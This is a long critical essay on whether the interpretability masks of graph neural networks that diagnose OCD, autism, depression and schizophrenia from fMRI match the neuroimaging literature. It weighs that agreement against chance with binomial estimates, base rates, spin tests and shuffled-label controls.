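The first dataset is named after a task in which people pick either the darker of two images or the one they prefer. The second is named after a task in which people choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery. Both have 23 patients, 28 controls and 420 images per person. Viswanath and colleagues don't mention whether the same people took part in both, but the identical numbers make it likely.

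The publications they cite for the tasks do not settle the question, because neither describes a group of 51. *OCD Influences Evidence Accumulation During Decision Making in Males but Not Females* (Ma, Megli and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices that 27 unmedicated patients and 31 controls made at a computer monitor. *Decision-making under uncertainty in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Pushkarskaya, Tolin and colleagues, 2015) tested 20 patients and 20 controls. The two publications share two authors, so one research group may well have scanned the same volunteers for both datasets.

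If it did, all four maps describe one sample of 51 people. Finding the same regions in two recordings of the same brains would still suggest that the method is stable. But any peculiarity of these 23 patients, such as moving more in the scanner than the controls, could affect every map. If both datasets use the same atlas, the maps also can't differ much in shape, because the clustering divides the brain into the same 60 patches each time.

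It also isn't entirely clear what people in the lottery dataset were doing in the scanner. One passage describes blocks of rest alternating with blocks of viewing and choosing lotteries, but the summary table lists the data as resting-state. This affects which earlier studies make a fair comparison, because the differences between patients and controls can depend on whether they are resting or making decisions.

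### The two cited works

The review by Menzies and colleagues revisits the orbitofronto-striatal model, the classical account of OCD. The model places the disorder in loops that run from the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, to the striatum, a group of deep structures that includes the caudate nucleus, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens. The loops then continue to the thalamus and back to the cortex.

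Menzies and colleagues surveyed research on brain structure, brain activity and cognition in OCD, and pooled functional MRI results in a meta-analysis. They found consistent abnormalities both in the classical circuit and outside it. *The Effects of Psychopharmacologic and Therapeutic Approaches on Neuro-imaging in Obsessive-compulsive Disorder* reports that they stressed that the classical circuit model might not be sufficient to explain the brain basis of the disorder. A review this broad is easy to agree with, because researchers could cite it for the classical circuit if their mask highlighted the orbitofrontal cortex, or for the other areas if it highlighted something else.

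Yang and colleagues give much more specific results. They scanned 15 unmedicated patients, 15 unaffected siblings of patients, and 30 healthy controls, all at rest for eight minutes. They calculated regional homogeneity, which measures how closely the signal in each voxel follows the signals of its immediate neighbours over time. The table compares their results with the mask and the classical circuit.

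| Region | SlepNet mask | Classical circuit | Regional homogeneity, patients compared with controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal lobe | Named, no side given | Outside it | Higher in the right superior part, lower in the left inferior part | Hit, with both directions present |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Named, no side given | Outside it | Higher on the right, and in the left middle frontal gyrus | Hit, on a different measure |
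| Left temporal areas | Named | Outside it | No difference on the left; lower in the right inferior temporal cortex and right parahippocampal gyrus | Miss, wrong side |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Not named | Central | No difference | Agrees with this study, misses the model |
| Striatum | Not named | Central | No difference | Agrees with this study, misses the model |
| Thalamus | Not named | Part of the loop | Lower on the left | Miss |

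The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is the best match, since the middle frontal gyrus forms a large part of it and the study therefore found increases on both sides. The temporal match fails unless one ignores the side. (Patients did have higher regional homogeneity than their siblings in the left parahippocampal gyrus, which is in the temporal lobe, but they did not differ from the controls there.)

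Even the prefrontal match is a problem for a claim about distinguishing patients from controls, because unaffected siblings also had higher regional homogeneity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Yang and colleagues therefore propose this as a possible sign of inherited risk. A classifier that relied on this feature would tend to label healthy siblings as patients. The size of the abnormality also did not correlate with patients' symptom severity in any region.

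The right prefrontal result is also statistically weak. Its reported t value is 3.05, but with groups of this size a voxel needs at least about 3.2 to pass the study's stated threshold of p < 0.001. The results table may list something other than the peak of each cluster, but if it does list peaks, the result is hard to reconcile with the threshold.

There is also a difference of measure. Regional homogeneity depends on differences between neighbouring voxels, and SlepNet never receives those, because it works with regional averages. Some trace can survive the averaging. If a region has n voxels, each with a variance of 1, and the average correlation between them is ρ, then the variance of their mean is

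(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With 27 voxels, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the variance of the averaged signal from 0.52 to 0.42. SlepNet could in principle detect this reduction, but standardising each region's signal before training, a common step, would remove it. The two methods may have highlighted the prefrontal cortex for unrelated reasons.

### The largest resting-state comparison

Much stronger evidence was available from *The functional connectome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Bruin, Abe and colleagues, 2023), a mega-analysis for ENIGMA-OCD, an international consortium that pools brain scans of people with the disorder. It combined the individual scans of 1,024 patients and 1,028 controls from 28 samples, whereas a meta-analysis combines published results. The comparisons adjusted for age, sex, head motion and the sample each person came from.

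The 318 usable regions gave 50,403 connections to compare. Of these, 194 were significantly weaker in patients than in controls, by 0.13 to 0.27 standard deviations. Even for the largest difference, the bell curves of the two groups would overlap by about 89%. Most of the weaker connections were in the sensorimotor network, which handles movement and touch. Others involved the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the hippocampus. Only a few connections were stronger in patients, mainly those between the thalamus and sensorimotor areas.

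The three areas from the SlepNet maps do not stand out, though one can find partial matches:

- **Parietal lobe.** The precuneus is parietal, and so is the postcentral gyrus, which belongs to the sensorimotor network. The main finding of the mega-analysis is therefore a hit if "parietal lobe" includes the touch areas at its front edge, and probably a miss if it means the association areas further back.
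- **Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.** Connections between the left ventrolateral and the dorsal prefrontal cortex were weaker. In adults alone, a connection between the right lateral prefrontal cortex and the left postcentral gyrus was stronger.
- **Left temporal areas.** The hippocampus on both sides had weaker connections, including some with a temporoparietal network. Nothing singles out the left temporal lobe.

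The mega-analysis also found that regional homogeneity was 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations lower in parts of the visual cortex and in the right parieto-occipital cortex, and that no region had higher values. It did not reproduce the increases that Yang and colleagues found in the dorsolateral prefrontal and superior parietal cortex, which are the closest matches to the mask.

Sample size probably explains much of this. Multiplying a t value from two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) converts it into standard deviations. For 15 patients and 30 controls the factor is 0.32, so the t values in the smaller study imply differences of about 0.9 to 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the largest difference in regional homogeneity that the mega-analysis found among 2,052 people. Some of the gap arises because the small study describes selected clusters while the mega-analysis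 averages over whole regions. But small studies reach significance mainly when chance inflates the estimate, and an increase anywhere near 0.9 standard deviations over a whole region would have been obvious in the larger sample.

Bruin and colleagues point out that earlier work, including the meta-analysis by Qing, Gu and Li (2021), *Abnormalities of Localized Connectivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, had reported regions with increases. They, too, suggest that results from smaller studies may not generalise. Pooling published results cannot fully correct for this if journals are more likely to publish small studies with striking findings.

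### Classification and medication

Bruin and colleagues also trained a classifier, a linear support vector machine, to tell patients from controls. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC ranged from 0.567 to 0.673, depending on the type of brain measurement. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the highest AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 62% in groups of equal size.

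Medicated patients were easier to distinguish from controls (AUC 0.702) than unmedicated patients were (AUC 0.608). In the group comparisons, medicated patients differed from controls by 0.30 to 0.38 standard deviations in the significant connections, while unmedicated patients showed no significant differences. But the abnormalities can't be attributed to medication alone, because the connections that were weaker in the full sample were also weaker in unmedicated patients, often by a similar amount, and a direct comparison of the two patient groups found no significant difference.

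Medication is a greater concern with structural scans. An earlier ENIGMA-OCD study of these scans distinguished medicated from unmedicated patients with an AUC above 0.80, but all patients from controls with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.62. A network trained on such scans could therefore learn much more about medication use than about OCD.

SlepNet's patients were unmedicated, so medication cannot explain its results. The relevant comparison is therefore the AUC of 0.608, which is equivalent to an accuracy of about 58%. In their main comparison, Viswanath and colleagues report accuracies of 84.7% and 90.7% for the better version of SlepNet on the two datasets. Part of the gap could be real, since a single site recruits more similar patients and uses one scanner, and SlepNet can learn patterns that a linear classifier cannot. Bruin and colleagues mention small single-centre studies with accuracies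 of up to 93%. Flaws in the evaluation may account for much of the rest, because Viswanath and colleagues recorded the model with the highest test accuracy during training.

The network may have found a strong signal that is specific to these 51 people or this scanner, in which case studies of other patients are a poor guide to where the signal is. Alternatively, the accuracy may be inflated and the mask may partly reflect noise. In either case, the bright regions could still resemble findings in the literature.

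### The missing circuit

The atlas behind the OCD maps includes structures below the cortex, so the mask could have highlighted the striatum. Viswanath and colleagues do not comment on the absence of the striatum or the orbitofrontal cortex from the regions they name, although both are central to the model in the title of the review they cite. They don't publish the mask values, so one or both regions may have been fairly bright but not named in the text.

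If those regions really were dim, the most likely reason is that resting scans contain little information there about who has OCD. Bruin and colleagues found no OCD-related difference in connectivity between the frontal cortex and the striatum, even with 2,052 people. They conclude that models of OCD should give more weight to the sensorimotor network. On this point the mask is consistent with the best evidence but not with the classical model.

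This doesn't refute the classical model, because an abnormality that appears under provocation may be invisible at rest. Experiments that show patients emotionally charged material, for example, have found increased activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and putamen. The orbitofrontal cortex is also hard to measure with fMRI, because nearby air-filled sinuses distort the magnetic field and weaken the signal. Poor coverage is a common problem across the base of the brain. In the mega-analysis, the standard atlas regions for the amygdala and nucleus accumbens failed the coverage check, and small spheres had to be used to recover their signals.

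SlepNet's design may also make the mask less likely to highlight the circuit. The classical model describes communication between distant regions, but the mask has no score for the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum. The striatum is also small, and if the clustering put part of it in a patch with neighbouring tissue, the two shared one gate.

A more recent study, *Resting-state functional connectivity alterations in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025), found a difference in the striatum, though not in its link with the orbitofrontal cortex. It compared 263 unmedicated adults with OCD and 254 controls, scanned at five sites with a harmonised protocol. Patients had weaker connectivity between the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and the left cerebellum. A second analysis found a network of weaker connections spanning 249 regions. Because the patients were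 unmedicated, both results are further evidence that medication does not explain all the differences in OCD.

### How easy it is to find a match

Researchers could cite the network of 249 regions as support for almost any mask, whichever of those regions it highlighted. The method behind the network, network-based statistics, tests whether a connected set of links is larger than chance would produce. A positive result applies to the set as a whole and does not establish that any particular region in it is abnormal.

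More selective studies also offer plenty of choice. Someone whose mask highlights the left temporal lobe, and who wants a better reference than Yang and colleagues, could cite a study of 50 patients and 50 controls. *Decreased gray matter volume and dynamic functional alterations in medicine-free obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that the patients had less grey matter in the left superior temporal gyrus. That matches the side and the lobe, but it concerns tissue volume, which SlepNet's input does not measure.

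Findings for the parietal lobe also differ in direction. *Abnormal resting-state functional connectivity of the insula in medication-free patients* reported that the insula had higher connectivity with the precuneus and inferior parietal lobule in patients. *Abnormal static and dynamic functional connectivity of striatal subregions* reported that part of the striatum had higher connectivity with the precuneus and the right superior parietal gyrus. The mega-analysis, however, found mostly weaker connections. Because the SlepNet mask gives no direction, each of these results would count as agreeing with it.

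Results also depend on what people do in the scanner. The systematic review *Exploring functional connectivity in large-scale brain networks in obsessive-compulsive disorder* covers experiments in which patients switched between tasks or rules. Across three of them, with 177 patients in total, connectivity increased within the frontoparietal network, which includes much of the dorsolateral prefrontal and parietal cortex. Bruin and colleagues found weaker connections in parts of the same network when patients were at rest. A mask that highlights these two cortical areas matches both findings, so the match does not show which of them, if either, the classifier has picked up.

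The list of brain regions linked to OCD, which a mask can be checked against, keeps growing. In February 2026, the Carney Institute for Brain Science (2026) at Brown University described a study in which people with OCD named colours and shapes in a set order. They did as well as the controls but used more brain regions, including some that researchers had not specifically linked to OCD before, such as the middle temporal gyrus. A mask that highlighted this region would look more plausible now than in 2025, even though neither the mask nor the classifier had changed. A highlighted region with no support in the literature is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

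Choosing the references after seeing the map allows all this flexibility. Viswanath and colleagues don't report having chosen theirs in advance, and they don't explain why they used a study of 15 patients instead of the mega-analysis, which came out two years before SlepNet. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, since someone who sees a bright prefrontal cortex will naturally search for papers on OCD and the prefrontal cortex, and those papers are the most likely to report abnormalities there.

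Researchers could make a stricter comparison without new scans. They could take the absolute size of the group difference in each region from the mega-analysis and correlate it with the mask's values across the whole brain. Regions with large differences but low mask values would then count against the mask, as would regions with high mask values but no difference. The two atlases differ, so researchers would have to map one onto the other, and they should fix the rules for this before looking at the result.

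### What the match is worth

The agreement with earlier work is still some evidence that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex differs in OCD. SlepNet learned from scans and diagnoses, not from the literature, and Yang and colleagues recruited their patients in Beijing, so the two studies almost certainly have no participants in common. A real difference in the region would help explain why both studies identified it. The evidence would be stronger if the mega-analysis had confirmed the increase.

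Viswanath and colleagues present the map as only one of three outputs, alongside the classification and a compressed representation of each person's brain activity, and most of their results concern the other two. A poor match with the OCD literature would not make SlepNet a worse classifier. But they describe the mask's interpretability as "especially important in neuroscience applications", and the two references are the only outside evidence they offer that the OCD maps are right. How much those references should raise confidence in the maps depends on how often a mask that had learned nothing about OCD would match the literature equally well.

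## Agreement between studies and what chance would produce

If masks pick up real signs of a disorder, separate studies of that disorder should often highlight the same regions, even when they use different networks. To look for this agreement, Chan and colleagues searched PubMed and Scopus in October 2024 for papers that applied GNNs to fMRI, and got 158 and 480 results respectively. They kept 65 papers after removing duplicates, papers that did not predict one of four diagnoses from resting scans, and papers that did not clearly name what they had highlighted, such as those with only an unlabelled brain picture.

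| Disorder | Studies | Mean number of people | Mean accuracy | Regions that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 4 | 374 | 71.8% | Middle frontal gyrus |
| Autism | 42 | 661 | 76.1% | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
| Depression | 20 | 1,003 | 73.6% | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
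| Schizophrenia | 11 | 403 | 85.4% | Medial superior frontal gyrus, left lingual gyrus, left calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate gyrus, middle frontal gyrus |

(The studies add up to more than 65 because some papers covered several disorders.)

For autism, a region counted as recurring if it appeared in more than three studies, which is a low threshold, and the five regions that met it are broad areas. No connection between two specific regions recurred exactly. For depression, no feature appeared in most of the studies, and the most consistent results were for whole networks, the default mode and limbic networks. Chan and colleagues conclude that the highlighted features "vary greatly across studies on the same disorder".

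Some of the recurrence comes from the same authors reusing the same scans. Gu and colleagues published two methods and applied both to 533 scans from REST-meta-MDD. Three depression studies report the pallidum and three report the thalamus, and Gu and colleagues wrote two of the three in each case. In the autism tables, their two entries list the same eight regions.

The schizophrenia results are more encouraging in this respect, because the same regions recur in datasets from different countries. For instance, the models highlight the medial superior frontal gyrus in one Chinese sample and two American ones. However, a single paper analysed both American samples, which had 112 and 80 people.

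Apparent agreement between studies can also disappear on closer reading. Chan and colleagues write that two ADHD studies found weaker connections between the frontal and temporal lobes. But one of their examples, a connection from the left temporal pole to the right medial frontal lobe, has a plus sign in their table, which seems to mean that it was stronger in ADHD.

The lists are selective. Some authors list their top 10, 20 or 30 features, while others mention only a few, and the raw scores are usually unavailable. An author who mentions only a few regions will probably choose ones that are easy to discuss, which tend to be those supported by earlier studies. Two studies can then seem to agree because their authors had read the same literature. Authors can also easily leave out results that are harder to explain, though some still report them. One autism entry lists cerebrospinal fluid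 between the frontal lobe and the skull, and one schizophrenia entry lists a ventricle, which is a fluid-filled cavity. Neither contains nerve cells, so a network that uses them must be responding to something other than local brain activity, such as head motion or the size of the ventricles.

Only 6 of the 65 studies used objective metrics to check how robust their highlighted features were. Most of the others relied on comparing the features with the literature.

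### Different answers from the same scans

When two methods highlight different regions in the same people, variation in the disorder can't explain the disagreement, as it might between studies of different people. Zheng and colleagues applied two of their methods to 184 people from a Japanese collection that includes schizophrenia patients, using the same 116-region atlas. One method highlighted two connections, from the left hippocampus to the left parahippocampal gyrus and to the right hippocampus. The other highlighted six connections, three involving the orbital part of the middle frontal gyrus and three involving the left insula, and none of them included a region highlighted by the first method.

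Chan and colleagues suggest that the scoring methods may explain why the lists differ. The networks also differed, and random variation in training may have contributed. Whatever the cause, at least one of the lists is badly incomplete as a description of how these patients differ from controls. Each list could still accurately reflect what its network used, since two networks can use different information to make similar predictions.

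Either list would be easy to defend with references. Researchers have long studied the hippocampus in schizophrenia. The second list includes the anterior cingulate, which Chan and colleagues name among the regions that earlier studies linked to cognitive problems in schizophrenia. If the literature supports both lists, we can't use it to decide which one to believe.

The same thing happened with depression when Zheng and colleagues applied three methods to 1,604 scans from REST-meta-MDD. No connection appeared in more than one of the three resulting lists. One list centres on the left gyrus rectus, at the base of the frontal lobe, and another on the left middle temporal gyrus. The third has two connections between matching regions of the left and right hemispheres.

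### How much agreement chance would produce

Chan and colleagues do not estimate how many regions would recur by chance, but their autism tables allow a rough calculation. Of the 42 entries, 24 list anatomical regions and one lists functional systems such as "reward". Those 24 entries list one to nine regions each, about 4.5 on average.

Suppose that n studies each pick k regions at random from an atlas of N regions. Any given region then has a probability p = k/N of appearing in a given study, and its total number of mentions follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at least four mentions is

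P = 1 − Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where the sum runs over m = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m studies from n. Multiplying P by N gives the expected number of regions with four or more mentions.

If 25 studies each named six of 100 brain regions at random, a given region would have a 6% chance of being named in any one study and about a 6% chance of being named in at least four. About six regions would therefore reach four mentions by chance. With five regions per study, the expected number falls to between three and four.

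This assumes that all regions are equally likely to be picked, that the studies are independent, and that all of them use the same 100 labels. None of these assumptions is realistic, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Studies | Regions named by each | Labels available | Expected number with four or more mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, independent | 6 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 25, independent | 5 | 100 | 3.4 |
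| 24, independent | 4.5 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 24, independent | 4.5 | 50 | 8.2 |
| 24, in 12 identical pairs | 4.5 | 100 | 9.9 |

The fourth row is closest to how people compare studies. Most atlases have separate regions for the left and right hemispheres, but the review's list of recurring autism regions ignores the side. Merging the sides leaves only about 50 names in a typical atlas, which makes chance matches more likely. Broader names such as "prefrontal cortex" make them even more likely, because each covers many regions.

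The last row shows the effect of shared data. Most of the autism studies used ABIDE, so a chance peculiarity of those scans could lead many networks to the same region. If the studies came in pairs with identical results, a region would need only two independent mentions to reach four. Studies that share data don't usually agree that closely, so this row exaggerates the problem, but the two entries from Gu and colleagues do have identical results.

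The review lists five recurring regions, compared with the two expected by chance with 100 labels, but its list seems to be incomplete. In the same tables, the parahippocampal gyrus appears in five entries, and the putamen, the lingual gyrus and the cerebellum appear in four each. That brings the total to nine broad names, compared with about eight expected by chance when there are 50 to choose from. The overlap between autism studies is therefore about what random masks would produce. Some of the nine regions may still be involved in autism, but the number of recurring regions is not evidence that they are.

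The precuneus appears most often, in seven entries. By chance, a given label would get seven or more mentions only about 0.4% of the time, but with 50 labels, the chance that at least one would is roughly one in five. Six of the seven entries also use the first ABIDE release and the other uses the second, so they are much weaker evidence than seven independent samples would be. The precuneus is still a reasonable candidate for further study.

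Exact matches between connections would be far more informative. Fourteen of the autism entries report connections. If each study named three of the 6,670 connections in a 116-region atlas at random, the expected number of matches across the 91 pairs of studies would be 91 × 9 / 6,670 = 0.12. Even one match would be somewhat surprising, and Chan and colleagues found none. Real differences may be spread so thinly over many connections that each network picks up different ones, but in that case no single highlighted connection is a good biomarker.

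For depression they also report no recurring connections, but their tables seem to contain a few. The connections between the left and right superior parietal gyri, between the two insulas, and between the two thalami each appear in two entries. All three join matching regions on opposite sides of the brain. The signals of such pairs are usually strongly correlated in everyone, so graph neural networks may highlight these connections more often than others whatever the diagnosis. If so, chance matches are more likely than the calculation for random connections suggests.

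### Regions that fit many disorders

Regions also differ in how often researchers report them. If a region appears in a large share of all brain-imaging studies, finding it in the literature on one disorder is unremarkable. Neuroscientists discuss this problem under the name reverse inference, which means reasoning backwards from a region to a mental process or disorder. Such reasoning needs the base rate, the frequency with which the region appears in studies of any kind. In terms of odds,

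odds after the finding = odds before × P(region | disorder) / P(region | other conditions).

If 40% of OCD studies and 35% of studies of other conditions report a region, finding that region multiplies the odds in favour of OCD by only 1.14. A region reported in 10% of OCD studies and 2% of the others would multiply the odds by 5. It is easier to find references that support the first region, but the second is stronger evidence of OCD.

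Chan and colleagues describe a way to estimate these probabilities from BrainMap, a database of brain coordinates from thousands of experiments. Researchers can extract the experiments relevant to a disorder, record whether each region was active, and use a simple statistical classifier to estimate how strongly each region indicates the disorder. Searching only for papers that mention both the region and the disorder gives only the numerator of the fraction.

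Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*, publish lists that show how little some regions distinguish between disorders. They used NeuroQuery, a tool for summarising the brain-imaging literature, to find terms related to five childhood diagnoses: anxiety, ADHD, OCD, oppositional defiant disorder and conduct disorder. Each list has about two dozen terms. "Insula", "cingulate", "orbitofrontal", "frontal" and "occipital" appear in all five. "Precuneus", "prefrontal", "thalamus" and "cerebellum" each appear in four. A mask that highlighted the insula, the cingulate and the orbitofrontal cortex would therefore match the terms for any of the five disorders. (Some of the other terms are odd. The anxiety list includes "hope", and four of the lists include "motion", which could refer to head motion in the scanner.)

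Agreement between random masks also increases when some regions are more likely to be highlighted than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 regions are three times as likely to be highlighted as the other 80, perhaps because they are large or have strong connections. With 24 studies naming 4.5 regions each, the expected number of regions with four or more mentions rises from 2.1 to about 4.5, and nearly all of them come from those 20. The same regions would then tend to appear for every disorder.

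This is a problem for the four regions that Chan and colleagues propose as transdiagnostic biomarkers, or signs shared by several disorders: the thalamus for autism and depression, the lingual gyrus for depression and schizophrenia, the cingulate gyrus for autism and schizophrenia, and a frontal region for ADHD and schizophrenia. Lists of the same length as theirs, drawn at random from 50 names, would produce about two such overlaps on average. The other two could reflect biology that the disorders share, but regions with high base rates would produce the same pattern.

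As with OCD, research on depression and autism has not settled which brain regions a mask should highlight. Chan and colleagues cite a large effort that did not find a consistent diagnostic biomarker for depression, and a review that found no consensus yet in functional imaging research on autism.

Researchers have continued to match regions in this way since the review. In *Information Bottleneck-Guided Adaptive Hypergraph Transformer for Brain Disease Diagnosis*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 871 people from ABIDE and used statistical tests on its features to find the most important regions and groups of regions. They report that autistic people lacked connections with the right middle frontal gyrus and the right middle temporal gyrus, and they link this to problems with goal-related behaviour and self-consciousness, "further validating the conclusions of the previous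 study". Judging by its title, the study they cite, *Aberrant salience is related to dysfunctional self-referential processing in psychosis*, is about psychosis rather than autism, so any match would at most suggest that the regions matter for thinking about oneself.

Their list of top regions also includes the left precuneus and the right gyrus rectus. They cite research that found reduced activity there when autistic children and adolescents inferred mental states. This research does study autism, but people in ABIDE were resting during their scans. It also measured activity, which can fall during a task without any change in resting connectivity. Their result adds one more report of the precuneus, again from ABIDE scans.

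### How to test a match

The stricter comparison suggested for the OCD mask, correlating the whole mask with a whole reference map, would also work for other disorders. It requires scores for every region, which is one reason Chan and colleagues ask researchers to publish those scores in a spreadsheet, with coordinates and the sign of each effect where the method provides one.

Researchers should choose the reference map before training the network, ideally from a meta-analysis or mega-analysis that shares no participants with their own study. If they test only a few regions instead, they should name them in advance and count the ones the mask misses.

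It is harder to decide how large a correlation must be to be unlikely by chance. The usual formula treats every region as an independent observation, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar values, both in masks and in reference maps. Two smooth maps can easily correlate by chance, because if a large area of high values in one happens to overlap a similar area in the other, dozens of regions agree at once.

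SlepNet's OCD mask is an extreme case because it has at least 500 regions but only 60 gates. Suppose its correlation with a reference map is 0.15. Treating 500 regions as independent would give a p-value of about 0.001. But if the reference map were equally patchy, there would be only 60 independent values, and the p-value would be 0.25.

A spin test deals with this by comparing the real result with maps that are just as smooth. It works as follows:

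1. Software inflates the surface of each hemisphere into a sphere and places the mask's values on it.
2. It rotates the sphere by a random angle, so that the bright areas keep their shapes and their distances from each other but land on different parts of the brain.
3. It calculates the correlation between the rotated mask and the reference map, and repeats the procedure thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of rotations that match the reference map at least as well as the real mask does.

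Spin tests cannot include the striatum, the thalamus or other deep structures because they are not on the cortical surface, although they are central to several theories of OCD and schizophrenia. Rotation also moves some values into the gap where the two hemispheres join and there is no cortex, so researchers need a rule for replacing them. Researchers can instead generate artificial maps with the same smoothness as the real map, a method that also works for deep structures.

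Passing a spin test would show that the mask resembles the reference map more closely than smoothness alone would explain, but not that the resemblance is specific to the disorder. The two might match because both have high values in well-connected regions, or because head motion affected both. To rule out the first explanation, researchers could compare the mask with reference maps for other disorders. If a mask from OCD patients matched a depression map as well as it matched the OCD map, its match with the OCD map would not be evidence about OCD in particular.

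Researchers could also randomly reassign the labels "patient" and "control", train the network again and compare the new mask with the same reference map. Masks trained on shuffled labels contain no information about the disorder but keep many of the method's other tendencies, such as a preference for large regions or the shapes of its clusters. If 30 out of 100 such masks matched the literature as well as the real mask did, the original match would be very weak evidence that the mask reflects the disorder. For SlepNet, this test would show whether the match with the OCD literature is better than chance, which the original comparison left open.

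### Matches built into the model

Even a good null model cannot make a comparison valid if the literature has already shaped the network. ConceptNeuro, the concept-guided network of Wang and colleagues, is the clearest example. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model, the NeuroQuery terms for each disorder and asked it for connections that would help with the diagnosis. It returned phrases such as "hyperconnectivity between amygdala and prefrontal cortex". The researchers filtered these candidates and kept the ones with the highest average connectivity across all participants. For each person, ConceptNeuro then scores every remaining candidate and predicts the diagnosis from those scores.

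An explanation from ConceptNeuro is always a ranking of statements that GPT-4.1 wrote from published findings, so it will resemble the literature whatever the scans contain. Of the 19 candidates on the unfiltered OCD list, 12 involve the orbitofrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the thalamus, so ConceptNeuro could hardly avoid highlighting the circuit in the classical account of the disorder. None of the 19 involves the sensorimotor network, so it could not have highlighted the main finding of the ENIGMA-OCD mega-analysis.

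Wang and colleagues also tried to build in the direction of each effect by penalizing weights whose sign contradicts the candidate's description. This penalty may not work as intended, because the printed formula applies it equally to every possible diagnosis. It therefore pushes the weights for "patient" and "control" in the same direction, while the prediction depends on the difference between them.

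They then asked clinical experts to select important connections, and compared these selections with the model's. The two top-ten lists shared 70% of their items for anxiety and 80% for OCD, which they interpret as evidence that the model captures clinically meaningful patterns. The strength of this evidence depends on how many connections the experts could choose from. If they chose from the unfiltered lists, which had 21 items for anxiety and 19 for OCD, two random selections of ten would share about half of their items on average. An overlap at least as large as the one reported would occur by chance about 6% of the time for anxiety and 2% for OCD. Filtering shortened the lists, which makes a large overlap by chance more likely. With 15 candidates left, for example, the probabilities would be 57% and 17%.

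The model and the experts agreed on four of the top five candidates for anxiety and two of the top five for OCD. Random selection would produce the anxiety result less than 2% of the time, even with 15 candidates. That result is probably not due to chance, but it does not have to reflect the diagnosis. The ranking depends on how similar a candidate's connections are to the person's whole brain graph, and does not include the weight the classifier gives the candidate. The classifier also receives a summary of the whole brain directly, so it can make predictions without using the candidates.

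Wang and colleagues provided stronger evidence by replacing the candidates with random ones. Accuracy fell to what they described as "close to chance level", which suggests that the content of the candidates matters. But the fall is surprisingly large, because an ordinary graph network with no candidates reached 61% for anxiety and 70% for OCD, and the direct route from the whole brain was presumably still there. The random candidates may have disrupted training in some other way. Using the ADHD candidates to detect OCD would be a more informative test. If the OCD candidates did clearly better, the scans would provide some support for them, which agreement with experts cannot do.

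Prior knowledge can still help a network learn from limited data, and ConceptNeuro was more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks in every comparison that Wang and colleagues report. They acknowledge that the explanations can only be as good as the candidates, and that the assumed directions may not hold for everyone. But when an explanation agrees with knowledge that was built into the network, it is a mistake to treat that agreement as confirmation.

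Prior knowledge can also enter a network less visibly. Liao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Brain-to-Population Graph Learning Framework for Diagnosing Brain Disorders*, used GPT-4 to write a profile of each brain region. They instructed it to describe the region's structure, functions and "clinical correlates". In a further prompt, they requested up to ten key concepts per region and gave an example for the left nucleus accumbens that included "Addiction", "Depression" and "Schizophrenia". Software then converted the text for each region into a list of numbers, and the network joined regions with similar descriptions.

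In this brain graph, two regions may be neighbours partly because publications have linked both to depression. Message passing mixes the data of neighbours, so if one region helps the network recognise depressed patients, the other may be highlighted too. This makes a match with the literature more likely than it would be in a graph built from the scans alone, though not guaranteed, because the data at each node still come from the scans.

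Many other designs contain a weaker version of this. Chan and colleagues describe models that merge regions according to known functional systems, and others whose training penalises differences between regions of the same system. When such a model highlights the default mode network as a unit, the grouping comes from the model's design, and only the choice of that system over the others can come from the scans.

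Liao and colleagues found that edges based on descriptions gave an accuracy 0.7 percentage points higher than edges based on ordinary correlations. The two kinds of graph give each region different neighbours, so they could lead a model to highlight quite different regions even though they predict diagnoses almost equally well.

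## Simulated data with a known answer

Nobody knows the complete set of brain regions that OCD, autism or depression affects, so a mask from real scans can't be checked against a known answer. Comparing it with earlier studies is a weak substitute, which Chan and colleagues call "subjective and inconsistent". When a mask highlights an unexpected region, the mask may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something it shouldn't, such as head motion. Siegel, Cole and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) that nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing the right answer. In a simulation, researchers decide which nodes carry the signal, train the network, and check whether the mask highlights those nodes.

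### SlepNet's three artificial graphs

Viswanath and colleagues tested SlepNet's mask on three artificial graphs with 150 nodes each. In the first, the nodes form three rings of 50, and only the middle ring carries information. The second has three groups of randomly linked nodes, and one group is informative. The third is a single random graph with a dense, informative patch near its centre. The remaining nodes in each graph contain Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). The mask recovered the informative nodes with 100% accuracy.

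This check is useful because the training objective does not itself close the gates of uninformative nodes, so the mask might not have separated useful nodes from useless ones. However, Viswanath and colleagues don't say how strong the signal was, or what cut-off they used to score the graded mask values as right or wrong. They also don't compare the mask with a simple test of each node on its own, which might have found the same nodes.

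The clustering step probably made the task much easier. All nodes in a cluster share one gate, so a cluster with both informative and noisy nodes would cause errors whether its gate was open or closed. If the mask made no errors, the clustering had already separated the informative nodes from the noisy ones, and training only had to determine which gates to open.

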